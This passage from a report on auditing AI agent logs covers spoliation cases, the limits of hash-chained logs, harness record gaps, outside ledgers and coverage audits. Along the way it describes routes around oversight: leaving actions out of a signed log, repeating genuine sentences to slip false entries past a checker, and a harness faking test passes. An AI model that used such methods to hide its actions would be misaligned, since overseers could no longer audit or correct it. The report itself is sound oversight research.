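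The other side also has to know that records are missing. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) complained that Google hadn't disclosed its deletion policy until January 2023, more than two years after the department sued over search. In 2023 Google changed its default to saving chats, and employees who have to preserve evidence can no longer turn chat history off. The change is probably the most useful result of the dispute, since it protects evidence even when people forget to save it.

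### A complete video and an incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The car recorded all of this.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Cruise wrote the reports itself, and the first ones left out the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met regulators to show them the video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had planned to rely on the video to inform regulators of the dragging. Connection problems probably kept the regulators from seeing the video clearly and in full, and the staff didn't mention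 the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report its crashes in more detail for at least two years. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise had the full record but left out the most important part when it described the crash, so better logging wouldn't have helped. The regulators needed a copy of the video file. Requiring Cruise to attach the original record to its incident report would probably have settled the matter within days. None of the AI incident-reporting laws in California, New York or the EU seems to require companies to do this.

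### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

Another case concerned an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to look for his phone, and his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla repeatedly denied having important data from the crash. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*, the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who used the wrecked car's computer to find the data and show that Tesla had had it all along. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data wasn't there.

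In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The company has to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault. In February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

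The appeal was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla and objects to the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new duty to install non-standard safety features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

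The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla hid the data on purpose. The jury was deciding who was responsible for the crash, and nobody outside the jury knows how much the dispute over the data influenced it. But the second copy was valuable whatever Tesla's motive, because once the plaintiffs had the data, they no longer had to prove why Tesla hadn't produced it. An adverse inference would only have let the jury guess what the data contained.

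For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a log that the customer or a testing partner keeps on its own system. The log helps only if its holder can read it, and customers can't read encrypted reasoning. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case needed a specialist to read the data, and hiring one might have cost too much for a smaller claim.

### Where AI logging differs

Automatic recording is much easier for AI than for the police or the banks. An officer has to wear a camera, and a bank can't see into an employee's private phone, but a harness can log every prompt and tool call without anyone having to start the recording. The objection that firms have no achievable way to comply is therefore weaker for an AI developer's own systems. It still applies when employees use personal chatbot accounts for work, much as a banker might use WhatsApp.

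Automatic capture also means that fewer people can leave things out of the record. Reviewers have fewer people to watch, but each of them can do more damage. An officer who keeps a camera off leaves one encounter unrecorded, and an employee who keeps chat history off leaves a few messages unrecorded, but an engineer who changes one logging setting can leave out a million interactions.

The body camera results don't apply directly to AI agents either. Cameras may reduce police use of force because officers fear punishment. AI agents may not respond to being recorded in the same way, so the 37% figure can't be used to predict how much better they would behave. Mandatory logging could still influence the engineers and managers who decide what the agents may do.

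AI interactions are also far more numerous and often have no human witness. A person hurt by an officer can complain even if the camera was off, and the crashes in San Francisco and Key Largo were impossible to overlook. But some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. If the log of such a run had been missing, probably nobody would have known to ask for it. Remedies that start with a victim or a lawsuit, such as adverse inferences, are therefore likely to reach fewer cases in AI.

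No court, regulator or outside investigator seems to have shown that an AI developer deliberately kept harmful interactions out of its logs, which is the largest gap in the comparison. The closest examples from 2026, Anthropic's overlooked transcripts and the limits OpenAI set on METR's investigation, are much milder. Google also develops AI, but its deleted chats were between employees, not logs of its models.

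The lack of a proven case is some reason not to assume bad faith, but it isn't strong evidence that selective logging doesn't happen. Google's deletion default lasted about fifteen years, and JPMorgan's staff used private messages for at least two years before regulators penalised the firm. Companies have run large numbers of AI agents for only a short time, and outsiders have examined the logs of very few of them.

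## Can a log that passes every integrity check still be incomplete?

A log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete, because the checks cover only the entries in the log and can't detect an event the system never wrote down. Companies often offer signed, tamper-evident logs as audit trails. A reviewer who accepts one as a full account of what an agent did is trusting the software that wrote it to have recorded everything.

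### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches it. The operator builds the log in four steps:

1. The system writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. The result is a hash chain.
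3. The operator signs the latest hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. The operator leaves a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, with another party.

The fourth step is necessary because the operator holds the signing key. Without a checkpoint stored elsewhere, the operator could alter an old entry, recompute every later hash and sign the new chain.

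Suppose an agent pays four invoices, for $120, $450, $80 and $300. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simplified one that starts at 0. For each invoice, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new amount and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes $45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 0 × 7 + 120 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
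| 2 | $450 | 120 × 7 + 450 = 1,290 | 290 | 885 |
| 3 | $80 | 290 × 7 + 80 = 2,110 | 110 | 275 |
| 4 | $300 | 110 × 7 + 300 = 1,070 | 070 | 225 |

The operator leaves the last hash, 070, with an outside auditor. If an employee later changes entry 2 to $45, the stored hash of 290 no longer fits the amount. If he also recomputes the rest of the chain, it ends in 225, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. (The toy version is easy to cheat, since $1,450 would give the same hash as $450. A real hash function prevents this.)

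Suppose the agent also paid $9,000 to a stranger between the second and third invoices, and the harness never recorded it. The log contains the same four amounts, so the chain still ends in 070, and the signature and checkpoint are still valid. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the harness gives the next number to whatever it writes next.

The researchers who developed these logs understood this limit. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) described a method that takes little computation and protects a log on a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so the attacker can't forge entries from before the takeover. But they point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, that nothing can protect later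 entries, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. A company that logs its own agents controls the machine from the first entry, so if it wants to hide something, this limit applies to the whole log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logger can never be trusted. Other programs send it events, receive signed receipts and pass them to auditors, who can later demand proof that the events are still in the log. The guarantee covers an event only "once correctly inserted". In an agent harness, the same program usually produces the events and writes the log, so if it skips an event, nobody holds a receipt for it.

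### Two histories that leave the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this problem into a short proof. It considers a firm that claims every action of its agent met a stated policy, and makes these assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never invents one.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter that record.
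- The reviewer follows a fixed rule and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

If the claim is true in one history and false in another, but both would leave the reviewer with exactly the same records, the reviewer has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

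For example, an agent might send emails *a* and *b* with approval and log both. If it also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log, the log would still list only *a* and *b*.

A reviewer can never support the claim that no violation occurred if a hidden violation could always be added without changing the independent records. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one added violation that the audited party left out of its log. The independent records are the same in both, so the reviewer has to answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the party's own entries don't help, because the omission doesn't change any of them. The same argument applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded that a person approved an email, the independent records also fit a history in which nobody did.

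A single proven violation is enough to refute a company's claim that there were none, even if many other records are missing. But the company can't use the same incomplete log to prove that claim.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but dropping it would only add possible histories, so the claim would be no easier to support. A more important limit is that the proof only covers claims about *every* action. Partial records could support a weaker claim, such as that at least 95% of emails had approval, but the chapter doesn't cover sampling. The chapter's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway log doesn't prove much if an email can leave by another route.

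### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the paper limits the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and requires that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand. Three systems keep relevant records: the agent's own log, the authorisation server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway, which logs each delivery with a hash of the attachment.

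For one email, all three records match. For another, the agent's chat interface logged a click on "confirm", but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone makes the firm's claim false. For a third email, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so the verdict is "undecidable", because the lost log may have contained an approval.

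In the last part of the case, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching approval, but the rule covers only what the agent sends, so whether this email broke the rule is also undecidable. The gateway could have settled the question by recording which program sent the message.

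The case is a teaching example. No agent ran, and nobody has tested the method. The chapter outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some records, re-sign the trimmed logs and count how often reviewers reach the right verdict. The proof doesn't depend on this test, but the test would show whether auditors can apply the method correctly and in a reasonable time.

### What harnesses leave out

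Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an audit log that the software only adds to, and the other thirteen don't keep even that. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework with an independently checkable record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but the human checkers examined only other properties. The sample excludes Claude Code because its source isn't public. The finding covers only what the frameworks provide by themselves, and a firm can add a gateway around any of them.

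Next, the researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This result is expected from the four-invoice example, and the experiment confirms it on a working harness.

More worryingly, records also had gaps when nobody had tampered with the software. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In a set of runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because they came in a batch and 14 because they contained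 an argument it doesn't accept. Most of the missing calls were therefore never carried out, but a safety review still needs to see what the model attempted.

The number of misleading SWE-agent records also depended on the model. By a slightly narrower count, 4 of 28 were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm that switches models could therefore start losing entries without changing its logging software. Of 365 unaltered records across all harnesses, 33 (9%) would have misled a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those, and the other harnesses, which did much better, produced 2.

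### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader can detect an omission that a seal can't reveal. They took records of short coding tasks from five harnesses and altered 115 of them, each in one place, by removing, changing or adding an item. They refined the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one, although a model from a second company still did slightly better than chance. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then read the records one at a time.

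| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues treat Sonnet 5 as the best model for detecting altered records. Gemini caught many more alterations, but mainly because it flagged more records in general, including clean ones. For both models, the share of altered records flagged was about 44 points higher than the share of clean records flagged. Sonnet would be more useful in practice because it flags fewer clean records, and most records are presumably clean. Even so, if 100 of 10,000 records were altered, Sonnet would flag about 49 of them along with about 500 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

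Omissions were harder to spot than additions, with Sonnet detecting 39% of the removed items and 66% of the added ones. When the researchers asked it directly whether the aider records were faithful, it answered no for 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 invented statements about passing tests, probably because nothing else in those records showed the tests running, but a missing reply doesn't leave that kind of contradiction.

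The records still helped the readers. In 91% of runs, Sonnet correctly identified the software fault the agent had worked on, compared with 17% when it saw only the final code. But it overestimated how well supported its answers were. It claimed that 87% of the passages it quoted rested on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that 69% did. Gemini claimed 96%, and the check found 41%. This is a problem for reviews that rely on AI analysis, because a confident summary may mostly repeat the agent's own account.

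### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A second writer is a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one from a proxy between the harness and the model, which logs every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer, which logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Their combined entries form a ledger, which software compares with the harness's record. Entries missing from the record are omissions, while those found only in the record are inventions or alterations.

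In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before producing 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It also revealed real gaps in 15 of SWE-agent's supposedly clean records, which is how the researchers found the rejected tool calls in these runs. In later runs on two more harnesses, it detected 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. With no false alarms in 140 clean records, the true rate is probably below about 2%. The rules also flagged every record that the researchers compared with the ledger of an unrelated run, so they weren't too lenient to flag anything.

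In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 clean records. Harnesses write some text that never reaches the model, such as a closing status message, and the rules have to exempt it. After the researchers added more exemptions, the comparison flagged only one clean record. A company that applies this method to a new harness should expect false alarms at first, and each exemption it adds could allow an alteration to go undetected.

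The method also failed in more interesting ways:

- *The last tool result.* One missed alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final result of a run. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so it never passed through the proxy.
- *Repeated sentences.* The researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to slip false entries into 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A one-line repair caught all 50 attempts in the second round, at the price of false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records in one format.
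- *A harness that also lies to the model.* In some runs, the harness replaced a failed test result with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The proxy then faithfully recorded the lie. The monitor on the computer had logged that the test program ended with an error, and this exposed all 11 lies without a false alarm in 14 honest runs.

The ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. The ledger needs to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but the version the researchers built stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

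These results are strong for such a simple method, but the experiments covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the same team built both the ledger and the alterations. The researchers always knew which runs had taken place. They tested for items missing from a record, but not for entire runs that a company had hidden. An auditor would need an independent count of runs to notice those.

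### What a second writer needs

First, it has to sit on a route that no action can bypass. In the strictest *Hearsay* test, the harness ran in a closed network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection got around it. Agents in ordinary firms usually have many exits, and a mail gateway won't record a file that an agent uploads to a website. A firm therefore needs a second writer for each kind of action that could do harm. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that standards require firms to name one for each.

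Separate control is harder to arrange. If the same engineers run the harness and the ledger, they can alter both. A proxy like the one Kainan and Hershman suggest is part of the operator's log if the operator controls it. Dai and colleagues accept that their own ledger depends on an honest operator unless someone else has a copy. In their main test, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies (73%). A customer with zero data retention would normally have none to retrieve.

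When a frontier developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs its own model in its own harness, it is also the model provider, so the provider's copy of the record belongs to the company under review. An outside testing partner, a cloud host or an independent custodian would have to keep the second record. A gateway run by another team in the same company can still catch a faulty harness or one dishonest team, but it is much weaker protection against a decision by senior management to omit records.

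The two records also need matching identifiers. Without them, a reviewer who finds 900 emails in one log and 904 in the other has to match them by time and recipient, and may not be able to tell which four are extra. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, however, that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

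Keeping a second record can create another privacy risk, but that record doesn't have to contain everything. The gateway could store the recipient, an identifier and a hash of the attachment. The reviewer could then confirm that the agent sent the approved file, even though the gateway kept no readable copy.

Even a well-placed second writer can record only that an account approved an email, not whether the person read it. A proxy can't make encrypted reasoning readable. If a tool returns false information, the ledger and the log may agree and both be wrong. Giving a reviewer the ledger as extra reading doesn't help much. In the main runs, it changed how often the AI readers identified the fault by only about two points. The benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically.

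### Why seals are still worth having

Hash chains and signatures are still useful, because people often learn that a record is damaging only long after the system wrote it. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, came to light in August. There is no sign that anyone tried to remove the evidence, but if a checkpoint had left the company in January, nobody could have altered or deleted those entries in August without detection. To get around a seal, someone has to keep the event out of the log when it happens, usually before anyone knows that it will matter. A seal also helps an honest company answer accusations that it rewrote its logs.

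Sealing a log already took little computing power in 2009. Crosby and Wallach built a prototype that handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. With a simple hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, which cuts the proof to 3 kilobytes because the auditor needs only the hashes along one branch. It also lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help a company that must follow privacy limits on retention.

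Integrity checks reveal tampering only if someone runs them. Crosby and Wallach warn that if the logger knows nobody will audit a new entry, it can tamper with that entry undetected. The logger could also show different versions of the log to different people, so auditors need to compare the checkpoints they receive.

A ledger kept by a second writer also needs a seal, since someone could edit it later. Dai and colleagues link the rows of their ledger in a hash chain and use a public service to timestamp the latest row.

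## How can an outsider check how much was logged?

An outsider can check how much a company logged by comparing the log with totals that the logging team didn't produce, such as totals from billing meters, chip usage and network records. This is mostly counting, so the auditor doesn't have to read many conversations. It works well for finding large gaps but poorly for finding a handful of hidden runs.

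### Borrowing a test from financial auditing

Financial auditors call this the problem of completeness. When managers publish accounts, they implicitly make several claims, which auditors call assertions. The existence assertion is that the recorded sales really happened, and the completeness assertion is that every sale that happened is in the accounts.

Auditors test claims of existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the matching delivery notes. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes and looks for the matching ledger entries. Only the second test can reveal a sale that nobody entered. In a log audit, independent records take the place of the delivery notes.

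Unlike a financial auditor, a safety reviewer can't dismiss a gap just because it is small. An auditor can ignore $500 of missing sales at a company that sells $10 million a year, because it wouldn't change an investor's decision. But Anthropic's three July incidents came from only six of 141,006 runs, so a log missing only those six runs would omit all three incidents.

### The audit in seven steps

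1. The auditor lists every way the company runs its models, divides the list into classes, and gets the company to agree to it before anyone looks at logging figures. This is the in-scope population.
2. The auditor collects totals for each class from people outside the logging team.
3. The auditor compares those totals with the log, class by class.
4. The auditor matches individual entries in both directions, from the outside records to the log and from the log to the outside records.
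5. The auditor checks a sample of exception entries against other evidence.
6. The auditor asks for old records to see whether the company still has them.
7. The auditor reports the coverage of each class and whatever remains unexplained.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because an interaction left out of the agreed population won't be counted as missing. Anthropic overlooked a set of January transcripts this way in its July search. To find forgotten routes, the auditor can compare the list with the access keys the company has issued, the accounts that can load a model's weights, the departments that pay for computing, and the contracts with testing partners.

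A technical fault can also shrink the population without outsiders knowing. For its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic scanned its training environments for ones that might reward power-seeking, but the scan failed to run for 4% of them. Anthropic disclosed this in private correspondence after METR asked, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made it public. Anthropic staff did a basic check of the unscanned environments, which didn't look more worrying than the rest, and this largely reassured METR.

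### Where the outside totals come from

Billing records are usually the best source for customer use. The company loses money on any token it fails to count, and customers have a reason to complain if it counts too many. These records also exist for customers with zero data retention. If customers reach the model through a cloud company, that company measures their use separately.

Most internal use generates no invoices, so the auditor may have to start with the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models. Suppose the scheduling software shows that a company's chips spent 700,000 hours answering requests in March, and the log contains 1,260 billion tokens. If a chip produces between 1.8 and 2.0 million tokens an hour, the logged work needed between 630,000 and 700,000 chip-hours. The log might be complete, or it might be missing the work from up to 70,000 chip-hours (10% of the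 total).

That range is wide because speed varies with the model and the length of the request. The method could detect an entire research group working outside the log, but not a single break-in run of 5 million tokens, which would use less than three chip-hours.

Gateway and network records are better for checking individual events because they show connections, destinations and times. They can also show that a developer is wrong about which runs matter. For example, Anthropic thought its test machines were offline, and a routine comparison with network records might have shown months earlier that they weren't.

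Finance, scheduling and network teams still work for the company under audit, so totals from customers, cloud hosts and testing partners are stronger evidence. The auditor should get these totals directly from those outside parties.

### Ten billion tokens billed, 9.85 billion logged

Suppose a company's meters show 10.00 billion tokens in a month and its log contains 9.85 billion. The company has to explain the missing 150 million, or 1.5%. The gap could have innocent causes, such as requests that started before midnight on the last day and finished in the next month, failed attempts that the meter counted but a harness discarded, or two programs that count tokens differently. The auditor should ask for evidence of how many tokens each cause accounts for, because a plausible explanation without a number could be used to excuse a gap of any size.

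This comparison works only if the meter counts everything in scope and errors in the log don't cancel out. If 300 million tokens were missing and the log contained 150 million tokens of duplicate entries, the total would still be 9.85 billion, so the auditor also has to match individual entries in both directions.

The more serious weakness is that a total can hide a class of interactions that nobody logged at all. The invented company's figures might break down like this, in millions of tokens:

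| Class | Metered | Logged | Coverage | Explained with evidence | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use | 9,000 | 8,980 | 99.8% | 18 | 2 |
| Internal coding agents | 800 | 790 | 98.8% | 7 | 3 |
| Evaluations, safeguards on | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations, safeguards off | 120 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,850 | 98.5% | 25 | 125 |

An auditor who accepted any gap under 2% would have passed this company, even though it logged none of its most dangerous tests. Companies should therefore report coverage for each class of interaction, not just an overall percentage.

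Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap was in filtering, not logging, but the same arithmetic applies. If the company had handled 100 billion chats in that time (an invented figure), its classifiers would have covered 99.87% of them while missing all contractor chats for eleven months.

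### Planting test interactions

The auditor can also create interactions and check whether they were logged. People working for the auditor use ordinary accounts, put a random phrase in each interaction, and note the time. Later they ask the company for those interactions.

If the log loses 1% of interactions at random, the chance that it still contains all 300 planted tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds all 300 can therefore be about 95% confident that the random loss rate is below 1%. If three are missing, the best estimate of the loss rate is 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with none missing.

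Those figures hold only if tests are as likely to be logged as real interactions. The logging team might recognise the tests, and make sure to log them, because they all come from new accounts, arrive during office hours or contain odd phrases. The tests can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Suppose the system logs every short, harmless chat but loses 70% of runs in which an agent breaks into a server. If all 300 tests are short, harmless chats, all 300 will be logged and the tests won't reveal the missing runs.

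The auditor needs tests that resemble the interactions most likely to be missing from the logs, such as nine-hour runs, runs that crash, requests blocked by a filter, and work an agent passes to a subagent. A test that involves a break-in can target a practice server that the auditor owns. Someone at the company has to know about the tests in case they trigger an alarm, but that person shouldn't work on logging.

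Testing each class separately requires more tests. If the auditor divides 300 tests equally among six classes, each gets 50. Finding all 50 in the log only shows that the loss rate in that class is probably below about 6%. For a small but dangerous class, such as evaluations without safeguards, it may be easier to match every run than to plant tests.

Anthropic has already accepted a related kind of testing. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its monitoring, which means having people attack it deliberately to find weaknesses. METR's *Featured Research* lists a project later that month that did this for Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. A similar test of logging could ask attackers to complete a run without leaving a transcript.

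### Estimating what both records missed

If two parties record the same events, the overlap between their records can help estimate how many events both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some fish and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose an agent's log contains 9,000 emails and the mail gateway's record contains 8,000, with 7,600 in both. The log therefore contains 95% of the gateway's emails. If it also contains 95% of all emails, there were about 9,474 in total (9,000 ÷ 0.95). The two records together contain 9,400 different emails, so about 74 would be missing from both.

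The sampling error is small, about 19 emails either way. But the method assumes that the two records miss emails independently, and selective logging breaks that assumption. When the same events tend to be missing from both records, the method makes the log look more complete than it is. Suppose the agent sent another 1,000 emails through a private account that neither record covers. The overlap and the estimate of 9,474 wouldn't change, but the true number would be about 10,474, and the log would cover 86% of the emails, not 95%.

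Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the two systems use different identifiers and the auditor fails to match 100 emails that are in both, the overlap falls to 7,500 and the estimate rises to 9,600. That adds 126 emails that never existed, more than the 74 that the method was supposed to find. The estimate is therefore most useful when the two records share identifiers but have little else in common. A log from the harness and a record from the recipient's mail system would be a better pair than two logs that depend on the same network connection, because a single outage could affect both of those logs.

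### Asking for old records

To check how long a company keeps its log entries, an auditor can draw 100 interactions from last week's billing records and 100 from five months ago, and ask for the transcripts. An audit of last month's log alone would not show this. Suppose the company's policy is to keep everything for six months, but it finds only 99 of the recent transcripts and 71 of the older ones. It has probably lost between 20% and 39% of all its transcripts from five months ago.

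The auditor should then look at which 29 are missing. If they are spread evenly over teams and dates, a storage fault is a likely cause. If most came from one team's risky tests, the team may have logged selectively, which is more serious than a low average.

To make this test harder to defeat, the auditor has to choose the interactions from an outside record, because the log's own index would leave out anything already missing from it. A short deadline gives staff less time to reconstruct or edit a transcript. The auditor also has to open the files, since an index entry can remain after the text is gone. Auditors can also use planted tests to check for later deletion. A test from January that was in the log in February should still be there in June.

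### What companies report about their internal logs

The best public comparison of internal logging comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute surveys companies about which safeguards they require when many of their teams use a frontier model. One of the listed safeguards is logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days.

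| Survey | Companies that ticked this option | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zhipu AI, xAI | OpenAI referred to an answer about models with "Critical" capabilities |
| November 2025 | One company | OpenAI gave the same answer; one company ticked only other safeguards; another, apparently Google DeepMind, said its approach depended on the product and type of harm |
| Summer 2026 | One company | OpenAI referred to its description of monitoring; three respondents gave no answer |

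Five of nine companies returned the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't. Only two of the five respondents answered the logging question.

A tick for logging is a company's claim about itself, and a missing tick doesn't prove that a company keeps no logs. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of stored transcripts in 2026, so it had logs regardless of its survey answer. A company that ticks logging can also have weak controls. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, xAI ticked logging and no other safeguard, and reported no formal risk management requirements for internal use. In the institute's November survey, the company that ticked logging also said it restricted access to models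 without the usual safety training.

The question covers only broad internal use, which the survey distinguishes from access for the teams that develop or test a model. A company could therefore truthfully tick the box without logging any of its early tests. Thirty days would also have been too short for several of the 2026 incidents.

In its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI describes a monitor that runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and reads the full conversation, including the chain of thought and tool calls. That is broad, but an auditor would need to know which deployments count as "standard". A hacking evaluation like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might not count.

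The same survey asked whether companies log what outside evaluators do with a model before its release. Google DeepMind answered that it doesn't log or retain those inputs and outputs, although evaluators share some of them by agreement. OpenAI offers evaluators zero retention on request, where technically possible. This is reasonable, because a developer that could read an evaluator's tests could train its next model to pass them. But the evaluator may then hold the only copy, and an auditor who looked only at the developer's systems would find no record of the tests. The auditor needs to count the evaluator's log as part of the coverage for that class and test the evaluator's retention too.

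### Monitored is not the same as logged

Anthropic has published coverage figures by class, but they describe monitoring. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reproduces them from the company's report of that month, which covers the period up to July 15:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
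| Output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

This is the right format for a coverage report because an overall average would have hidden the difference between the first and last rows. If Anthropic samples requests individually, the monitor has about a 45% chance of reading at least one request from a 300-request agent run in the 0.2% class. But it might read a harmless step and miss the one that mattered. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to human reviewers.

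The table doesn't directly show how much Anthropic logged, because the company may well have stored traffic it didn't monitor, as its later search of stored transcripts suggests. Anthropic also produced both the shares and the totals behind them. According to the blog post, the report acknowledges that monitoring doesn't cover all agentic use and that there are simple ways to disable it, but Anthropic included the details only in the unredacted version.

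Coverage seems to have improved during 2026, though by an unclear amount. In March, METR put the coverage of Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 10% and recommended raising it to nearly 100%. Anthropic wrote in another risk document that it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. By September, it described after-the-fact monitoring of "nearly all internal agentic use". These figures may refer to different sets of interactions, so they don't form a trend. An auditor would ask Anthropic to recalculate them for the same classes.

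There is less information on retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that the company finished an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards, and sent the report to its leadership. An auditor testing old records should ask for that report first.

### What METR could verify at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are useful examples of outside checking. METR assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and broadly agreed with the company that the risk was very low. It mostly examined Anthropic's documents and answers, and didn't audit logs or count interactions.

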